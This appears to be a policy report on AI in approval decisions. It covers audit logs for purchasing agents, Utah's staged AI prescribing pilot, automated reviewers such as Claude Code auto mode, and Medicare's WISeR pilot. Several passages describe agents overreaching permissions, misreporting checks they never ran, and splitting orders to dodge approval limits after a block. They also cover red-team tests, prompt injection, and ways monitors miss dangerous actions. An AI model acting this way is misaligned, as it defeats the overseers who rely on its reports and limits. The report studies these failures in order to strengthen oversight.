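| What the agent found | Its searches and the results that each tool returned |
| What the reviewer knew | The screen as he saw it, with the versions of the documents behind it |
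| What he decided | His decision, reason and any edits, with the time and his authority |
| What happened next | The order as placed, any changes, and the delivery or return |

The log entries about tools should come from the software around the agent, as in Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, and not from the agent's own account, because an agent can report that it checked for a contract when it did not. The log should also include requests that nobody answered. Cloudflare's table accepts only "approved" or "rejected", so it would not record an expired request. Cloudflare describes the table as an immutable record, but the sample code creates an ordinary database table, so the city still has to make sure that neither the agent nor its owner can alter the entries.

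### Utah's staged handover of acne prescriptions

Utah is testing such a chain in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the regulator for the relevant profession also signs. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a skin care app company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

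According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only among approved treatment plans, based on photographs of the face and structured medical data. It may prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, but no pills. "Hard stops" block certain patients or pass them to a person. These patients include anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

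The state's account of the stages, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in some respects and looser in others than the one in the press:

| Stage | Press reports | The state's answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Second | The system prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly |
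| Third | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% |

The state's answers also cover a physiotherapy pilot, which may explain some of the differences. Nolla must follow the safety protocol attached to the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Any change to it needs written approval signed by all parties.

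The more important difference is that the system in the press reports moves to the next stage based on the number of patients, while the state bases the move on results. Physicians must agree with the system in at least 95% of cases, and it must miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". If it falls short, it stays at its current stage. Results are also a better test than the number of orders for a purchasing agent, since it can process 100 orders without handling them well.

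Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. In the first stage, that physician approves the treatment before the prescription goes out. In the later stages, the prescription goes out without prior approval, so the physician answers more for the system's rules and monitoring than for a judgement about one patient. A harmed patient still has someone to sue, because the contract forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, and the state requires insurance or self-insurance that covers the AI system.

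Separation of duties is less clear. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. He knows the system well, but he has a reason to want it to advance. The state's requirement of two independent physicians at the start and its plan to have outside auditors examine the decision records would both reduce this problem.

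Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has questioned whether the arrangement needs federal review. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device. In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter of concern about that pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

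Doctronic's pilot had moved slowly. After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, outsiders who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence that the system itself is safe, because a practitioner was checking everything it proposed.

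### What a clean run proves

Suppose physicians review n prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can have a lucky run. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper limit is about 3% after 100 prescriptions without an error, and about 0.6% after 500. If the system went on to treat 10,000 patients, a perfect record on the first 500 would still be compatible with about 60 bad prescriptions.

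These limits assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d, a clean run limits p × d, and the upper limit on p rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d):

| Clean cases | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch 59.6% | They catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% | 4% |

Yan and Anthropic measured the lower catch rates in quite different work, and physicians looking at acne may do much better. But any reviewer who sees only the patient's file will miss some errors. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, the physician will approve the same cream as the system. The reviews of Nolla's first 500 patients would also be a mix of two kinds, and a physician may read a prescription less closely once it has gone out.

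The cases used to judge an agent must also be similar to one another. Doctronic's system originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could advance, but Utah now requires 250 within each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over five groups, each group would have had 50, and 50 prescriptions without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%. With 250 in each group, that limit falls to 1.2%. Similarly, 500 good laptop orders are little evidence of how well an agent will handle its first contract for roof repairs.

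Only patients who should trigger a hard stop count when estimating how often the system misses one. Suppose 25 of the first 500 patients are pregnant and the system stops all 25. The upper limit on its rate of missed pregnancies is then about 11%, not the 0.6% it would be if all 500 patients counted. The city could test more such cases without putting anyone at risk by submitting invented patients, or invented orders from banned suppliers.

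Agreement with physicians is another measure. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagree with 15 of 300 prescriptions, the system meets Utah's 95% standard, but its long-run rate of disagreement could plausibly be almost 8%. The seriousness of each disagreement matters more than the percentage, because some disagreements are only about which of two equally good creams to prescribe. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians in Doctronic's pilot agreed with the system about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians and a system can all agree on a poor choice.

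### When an organisation can stop reviewing every case

A clean run can also help the library decide when to stop reviewing every laptop order. As in the earlier cost rule, a review is worth p × L × d, where L is the loss from a bad order. Since a clean run of n orders limits p × d to about 3 ÷ n, the same review is worth at most about:

3 × L ÷ n

If a bad order costs $2,000, the review could still be worth up to $60 after 100 clean orders. That figure falls to $10, the cost of the review, after 600 clean orders. A bad change to a supplier's bank account costs $9,000, so reaching $10 takes 2,700 clean changes. At a few changes a week, that would take the city more than ten years, so it should keep a person in that step.

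The catch rate cancels out of this formula, which makes it convenient but easy to misread. A run of 600 orders with no reported errors is a reason to stop paying for that review, but it does not prove that the orders were sound, because reviewers who examine nothing also report no errors. The library should therefore test its reviewers with planted errors before it stops the review.

After that, physicians have to use samples to detect any deterioration. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review a random 10%. If five of the 1,000 are bad, the sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them; if 20 are bad, the chance is 12%. Monthly samples of this size usually reveal a large problem but often miss a small one, and by the time physicians find a problem, most of the bad prescriptions have reached patients. Weekly samples reveal a problem sooner if each is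 large enough.

Checking only a fixed percentage of prescriptions is a weak rule for a small service. At 50 prescriptions a month, 10% is only five, and finding no errors in five rules out almost no error rate below 45%. Setting a minimum number, such as 100 a month or every case if there are fewer, would fix this.

### Returning an agent to closer review

Utah has set its conditions in advance. After a critical system failure, a data breach or severe harm to a patient, the company must report the event within 24 hours, stop prescribing without prior approval, and return to physician review of every prescription. Even in the sampling stage, physicians must immediately review any case with a reported harm or a clinical disagreement. The state can also end the agreement at any time.

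An organisation should reassess an agent when it changes, even if no harm has occurred. Hsu and colleagues treat a new model version, an added tool, wider credentials or a weaker control as a possible reason to withdraw earlier assurance. Depending on the change, the agent may need a full retest, a partial one or none. If the supplier of the library's agent replaces its language model, the 600 clean orders are evidence only about the old version. The city could rerun a stored set of old orders on the new version and review all live orders until the results are in. It should also set an expiry date for the assurance, in case something changes without anyone noticing.

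Minor errors found by sampling should trigger a return to full review only when they reach a set number, because a single one may be bad luck. If the agent's true error rate is 0.6%, a random sample of 100 orders will contain three or more errors only about 2% of the time. Three minor errors in such a sample would therefore be a reasonable threshold. Full review should also resume after a single payment to a thief.

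Returning to full review works only if people have time to do it. If the agent went from handling 100 orders a day to 600 while people checked a sample, the city has to limit it to 180 a day on the day full review resumes, because that is all the five purchasing officers can examine.

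## Can an AI system review what an agent asks to do?

An AI system can stop most of the plainly dangerous actions that a programming agent proposes. Whether it can judge ordinary office requests is much less clear, because a bad purchase rarely looks dangerous. An automated reviewer is a model or set of rules that allows, blocks or escalates what an agent proposes to do. The best documented is Claude Code's auto mode. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of them.

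Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is still the default for runs with no user present, for agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit, and for a configuration meant for US health data. Users can switch modes, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

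### How auto mode decides

Each proposed action goes through a fixed series of steps, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

1. Written rules settle the actions they cover. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval.
2. The software allows actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action before it happens.

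While auto mode is on, the software ignores the user's broadest "allow" rules, such as one that lets the agent run any program in a given language. These rules would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, "outside" means anything beyond the project folder and the online code stores already connected to it. A similar check on the library's purchasing agent would let it read the inventory but stop it from deleting last year's orders or emailing one supplier's quotation to another.

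The classifier also considers what the user asked for. Users can authorise many risky actions, but only by describing the exact action. Anthropic's example is that "clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a direct instruction to overwrite it does. Other actions are "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

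The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second pass also cleared some dangerous actions. In a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first pass to 17% after both.

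The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier with its explanations, and hostile text in a document cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

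### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee wanted read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action awaiting approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems.

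Mistaken blocks also do little harm when the agent can try again. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates above, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms, so a person who had to review every block would soon have good reason to stop reading them carefully.

### How Cursor and OpenAI do it

Cursor, a programming tool that runs agents on models from several developers, made a similar system called Auto-review its recommended default in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, actions on a trusted list run immediately. Where possible, other commands run in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. A classifier reviews the remaining actions.

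Cursor's classifier can open files before deciding whether to block an action. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a program may reveal nothing about what the program does. Opening files gives Cursor's classifier more evidence than Anthropic's has, but also exposes it to whatever someone has written in them. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

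Gomes and McPeak built part of their test from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, which they reduced to 6,122 labelled examples. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they took this to mean its instructions were unclear and revised them. They do not report what share of dangerous actions the classifier catches. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the feature as a convenience, "not a security boundary".

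OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an AI reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720. In a separate test on invented cases of overreach, the reviewer refused 90.3%. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the feature changes who reviews a request and does not give the agent more access.

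| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer can read | The user's messages and the proposed actions | The user's request, custom instructions, and files it opens | A condensed record that includes the agent's messages and the results of its actions |
| Model used as reviewer | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of April 2026 |
| When the work returns to a person | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent contests a block | When the agent finds no safer route, or after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

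### Harm in real sessions

The main evidence from real use is Anthropic's comparison of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions for harm on a scale of 0 to 10, and harm counted as serious from 7, the level of deleting records from a live database.

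These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the systems flagged all 63 harmful manual sessions and 937 harmless ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful. If they flagged all 63 harmful auto mode sessions and 2,562 harmless ones, the figure for auto mode would be 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Flagging could also bias the comparison in favor of manual mode. Anthropic does not give the number of flagged sessions or the total they came from, and it examined only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

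The users may have differed too, because auto mode was still optional. Cautious programmers may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where any mistake is serious. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do harm. A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random and count the harm across all their work.

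Because the grader is a model, it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier. The harmful actions that auto mode allows would then tend to go uncounted. Having people grade a sample of the sessions would show how much this matters.

### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode on invented cases designed to be hard. Apollo shared some of the cases that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on cases that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the cases the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

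Across all the cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes cases Anthropic had studied, so the rate for new ones may be higher. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because these cases were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

However, ordinary use is not necessarily easier for the classifier. The 17% miss rate came from real cases in which agents overreached while trying to help. It was measured on an earlier version of the classifier, and with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. An AI reviewer in an office could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "please sort out the laptops" and the agent took this as permission to buy six.

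In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried to mislead Claude models with instructions planted in the material they read. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode off, and none of 720 succeeded with it on. Nearly all the protection came from the models themselves, so the test shows little about how much auto mode adds.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its account of the design, it acknowledged that users who approve each action carefully might lose protection by switching to auto mode. An organisation can enforce the advice with a written rule that requires a person's approval for certain commands, because auto mode applies such rules before it runs the classifier.

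### Arguments for automated review

Unlike a human reviewer, a model does not tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions lengthened, while the testers' fell. But a classifier with a gap in its instructions can make the same mistake in every similar case, while a person might become suspicious the tenth time. Cursor's repeated tests also show that a model can give different answers to the same case.

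Automated review is also cheap enough to apply to everything. Anthropic's economists estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Suppose an automated check of a laptop order costs five cents and catches half of the bad orders. If 1% of orders are bad and each loses $2,000, the check prevents an average loss of $10 per order.

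This also lowers the value of human review. Only 0.5% of orders would still be bad, so a person who catches 80% of those would prevent an average loss of $8 per order, less than the $10 the review costs. The library could reasonably stop reviewing every order. But if the automated check catches only a tenth of the bad orders, human review would still prevent an average loss of $14.40 per order. The library therefore has to measure how many bad orders the automated check catches before it cuts back human review.

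Supporters also argue that automated review frees people for the hard cases. That works only if people then make up their own minds. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts worked with an AI agent on a policy question with several defensible choices along the way. A coin flip determined which option each agent favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The trial suggests that giving people the hard cases may not be enough to ensure they make the decisions themselves, unless they judge each case before they learn what the agent prefers. It does not show that the analysts decided badly, since neither option was wrong.

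### Arguments against it, and the replies

One objection is that similar models make similar mistakes, so a second model may approve what it should stop. Claude reviews Claude in auto mode, and an OpenAI model reviews Codex. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

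The obvious reply is to use a reviewer from another developer, as Cursor often does. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, suggest that this helps less than one might expect. If two models check the same bad requests and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they are unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. These figures come from readings of the models' internal activity, not from their written answers, but they are useful for an illustration in which each model misses 10% of bad orders:

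| Pair of models | Bad orders that both miss |
|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 1.0% |
| Same family (ρ = 0.36) | 4.2% |
| Different families (ρ = 0.26) | 3.3% |
| Same family, but one model misses only 5% | 2.9% |

In this example, halving one model's miss rate helps more than choosing a model from a different family. In the study, pairing across families barely changed how often both models accepted a false statement. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. A second model still catches many errors, but an office should not treat agreement between two models as if two independent people had checked the order.

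Another objection is that nobody is accountable for the classifier's decision. The classifier cannot be dismissed for a bad decision, and in most sessions the only reason Claude Code's agent receives is "Blocked by classifier". An organisation can answer this by giving the AI reviewer a named owner, as it would any other agent. The owner needs records, especially of the actions the reviewer allowed, because those may later need explaining. OpenAI's tool keeps transcripts of its reviews by default. But where the law requires a competent person to make the decision, an owner who only sets the rules is not enough.

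Automated reviewers also lack local knowledge. Auto mode may block a routine upload because nobody has specified that the destination belongs to the company. Anthropic lets organisations describe their trusted systems and sensitive data in ordinary sentences, but a purchasing officer may know things that nobody has thought to write down, such as that a supplier is close to bankruptcy or that the branch will shut next year. Individual developers can also add exceptions that override some of the organisation's rules, so Anthropic advises organisations to put absolute limits in a separate list that the software checks before the classifier runs.

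The companies that sell these agents also build the reviewers and publish most of the evidence for them. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. It helps that Apollo and Trajectory Labs ran outside tests and that OpenAI published its reviewer's code and policy. But Anthropic arranged both tests of auto mode and reported the results itself. A buyer can get better evidence by planting known errors in its own requests, which would also test the reviewer on the kind of work it will do.

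### What carries over to office approvals

The same basic design suits an office, which can let fixed rules handle clear cases, have a model check the rest, and reserve certain actions for people. The model could look for a changed bank account, a confidential file addressed to an outsider, or a request for more access than the task needs. Auto mode already checks for similar problems.

The order for six laptops would pass all of auto mode's tests because it destroys nothing, the library can return the laptops, and the supplier is on the city's list. The order would still be a mistake if the branch needed only four. To catch that, a reviewer would have to judge whether the purchase is sensible by comparing the order with the inventory and the number of people using the branch. The published miss rates do not cover that kind of judgement.

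An office reviewer would also have to read documents of a kind that are deliberately withheld from auto mode's classifier. It cannot check a price without the supplier's quotation, in which the supplier might include text meant to influence the model. To reduce this risk, ordinary software could extract the price, quantity and account number and pass only those to the reviewer.

Offices also need to take more care when they block a request. A programming agent that looks for another route after a block will often find a safer one, whereas a purchasing agent might split the order into two smaller ones, each below the approval limit. OpenAI tells Codex not to use a workaround to get the same outcome after a refusal, but an office should also have its purchasing system add up related orders and check the total against the limit.

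The hardest problem is finding out whether the reviewer works. Anthropic assembled only 52 real examples of overreach, even though programmers often notice mistakes quickly. A city may learn that it overpaid only when an auditor compares contracts months later. If the reviewer keeps missing a cheaper city contract that applies to two of the 200 orders a day, the city will place 250 overpriced orders in six months. People should therefore re-examine a random sample of approved orders every week, including those the reviewer rated perfectly safe.

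## What has happened where AI entered real approval decisions?

Since January 2026, private companies using AI have helped decide whether Medicare pays for certain treatments in six US states. Patients there now receive fewer of these treatments, and in the early months many requests took far longer than the promised three days. The researchers who measured the decline in treatments cannot say whether patients lost wasteful care or care they needed.

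Medicare is federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed permission before treating someone. It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state and plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

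### How a request moves through WISeR

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes three routes:

- The doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the technology company.
- The doctor sends them to the regional contractor that normally handles Medicare claims, which forwards them to the company.
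- The doctor treats the patient first and sends in a claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays.

CMS calls prior approval optional because of the third route, but a doctor who takes it risks not being paid.

The company compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It should typically answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient's life or health, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. After an approval, the contractor will generally pay the claim. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another physician.

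The doctor can also go ahead despite the refusal, after warning the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. The contractor then denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal. Because an appeal is possible only after treatment, the appeal figures leave out patients who give up when the request is refused. A low number of appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the refusals were sound.

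### Why only refusals need a clinician

The software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. California's law on health insurers divides the work the same way. A mistaken refusal can leave someone in pain, while a mistaken approval usually means Medicare pays for an unnecessary procedure, which can also injure the patient.

The rule also saves clinicians' time. In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). If software approves 620 of 1,000 requests and clinicians spend ten minutes on each of the others, they need about 63 hours, compared with 167 if they reviewed all 1,000.

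But nobody has to check the approvals, and Ohio nearly began with no review at all. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for that state, told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This would have met the rule about clinicians, because there would have been no refusals to review. Innovaccer's exchange with CMS is in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

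Reviews that need a doctor's signature can also be very quick. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours if each took ten minutes.

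Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software that used no AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients sued in a federal court in California, and in 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead. Cigna's system was less advanced than the tools WISeR's companies use, but it shows how a required signature can become a formality even when the software only matches codes.

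There is some evidence that people change the outcome in WISeR. In Texas, the approval rate rose from 62% to 84% after a physician review, so 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, or 58%, later succeeded. If the company's own clinicians overruled the software that often, they were not automatically confirming its refusals. But if most of these requests succeeded because the patient's doctor resubmitted them with missing documents, the increase mainly reflects incomplete first submissions. Either way, many patients or their doctors had to wait for a second review. The figures cover one state for a short period. For comparison, Medicare's private plans, which routinely use prior approval, often approve more than 90% of requests.

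### What the companies earn from refusals

CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves through their reviews, up to 20% according to EFF. A company could therefore earn up to $200 by refusing a $1,000 procedure if no paid claim follows, but it earns nothing by approving the request. Medicare's regional contractors also review some claims before payment, but CMS pays them based on the cost of the reviews, so their pay doesn't depend on what they decide.

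CMS says its other terms discourage wrongful refusals. The companies pay to process every resubmission, receive at most one payment per patient no matter how often the doctor resubmits, and lose the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits their decisions. Inaccurate or late decisions lower a company's quality score, which reduces its pay, and CMS can remove a company that is often inaccurate.

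EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Whether that deters wrongful refusals depends on how many a company makes. Suppose a company earns $200 from each of 5,000 sound refusals, for a total of $1 million. If it also made 300 wrongful refusals that nobody reversed, its total after a 10% cut would be $954,000, so it would have done better to approve those requests. With 1,000 wrongful refusals, the total after the cut would be $1.08 million, and the company would come out ahead. The break-even point is about 556 wrongful refusals. This example leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions, but it shows that a percentage cut can deter a small number of wrongful refusals while leaving a large number profitable. Above the break-even point, deterrence would depend on the threat of removal.

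The payment terms could also influence the clinicians who must sign the refusals, because their employer earns more when they agree with the software. There is no direct evidence that this changes their decisions. Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved. That is unusual, but many requests may have lacked the required documents or fallen outside the coverage rules. The doctors requesting approval also have a financial interest, since they are paid for the procedures they perform.

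It would be safer to pay the companies a fixed fee per request, adjusted for accuracy as judged by outside doctors. This would remove the reward for refusing requests, but it would also give companies a reason to hurry, so CMS would still need to check samples of their work.

### Delays in the first months

CMS's own records show that the companies often missed the three-day limit at the start. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or their patterns of refusals. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of over 800 pages of further records in October, and Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the replies:

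| State and company | What CMS complained of | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical, did not affect clinical review, and followed a late, rushed start |
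| Washington, Virtix | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its refusals raised questions | None in the release |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Its online portal had not opened by an extended deadline of 5 February | None in the release |

Hospitals report longer delays under the WISeR pilot. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Sen. Cantwell's office published the results in a report critical of the pilot. According to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion often took four to eight. Large hospital systems such as the University of Washington Medical System reported average response times of 15 to 20 days for both urgent and routine requests.

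The hospitals' figures and CMS's limit measure different periods. The three-day limit starts when a company receives a request and restarts with each resubmission. A patient's wait also includes any time the request spends with the regional contractor, the time the doctor needs to find missing records, and the wait for an appointment after approval. A patient could therefore wait several extra weeks for an injection even if the company answers both the original request and a resubmission on time. The hospitals also have a financial interest, because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, and 16 hospitals in one state may not be typical. But CMS's letters confirm that serious delays occurred in other states too.

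Doctors in Ohio described the effects in feedback forms that CMS collected in March. One practice said patients were calling its offices "crying in pain" while they waited. Another respondent said some cases had gone over a month and a half without the tracking number a doctor needs for the claim. According to RISE, hospitals in Washington increasingly scheduled procedures by approval date instead of urgency. An approval system can thus change who is treated first, even if it eventually approves everyone.

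These delays are weak evidence of how fast AI can review a request. A model may reach a decision in seconds, but the doctor still has to wait if the portal is closed or nobody sends the letter. Most of the companies' explanations concern the rushed launch, only six months after CMS announced the pilot. An organisation that adds AI to an approval workflow should therefore measure the time from the first request to a usable decision and report the slowest cases separately, because an average of three days could hide a request that waits 83 days.

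### Fewer treatments in the pilot states

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a short study in the medical journal JAMA by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. They compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country, using 2024 and 2025 to establish the earlier trends. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of the other targeted treatments combined was nearly 20% lower.

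Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that treatments the pilot did not target showed no significant change. This makes it less likely that something unrelated, such as a general shortage of appointments, caused the fall. He also notes that the records were not restricted to Medicare patients, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. If half the patients in the records had needed approval and the others were unaffected, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those who needed it. The gap between the two figures would be smaller if doctors began to offer fewer injections to everyone.

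Use can fall for several reasons besides refusals. Some patients were still waiting for treatment when the study period ended. Some doctors may have stopped proposing treatments they knew did not meet the rules, which is what CMS wanted, and others may have given up on suitable treatments because of the paperwork. The fall was largest in the first three months and then became smaller, which fits both the companies gradually clearing a backlog and doctors learning what the companies wanted to see. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and asks whether the extra work is justified if the pilot changes little about who gets care.

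The study also does not isolate the effect of AI. It compares states where doctors needed approval with states where they did not, so clinicians reviewing every request by hand might have produced the same fall. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, CMS could randomly assign requests to AI-assisted or ordinary review, pay both reviewers in the same way, and compare waiting times, refusals and errors.

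### CMS's case for the pilot

CMS argues that unnecessary procedures waste money and can harm patients by causing pain, bleeding and infection. WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged but enforces them earlier, so a doctor who gets approval knows in advance that Medicare will generally pay. Medical Economics quoted CMS's administrator, Mehmet Oz, as saying the pilot would protect patients from "unnecessary and often costly procedures". CMS excludes emergency treatment from the pilot and says it will exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

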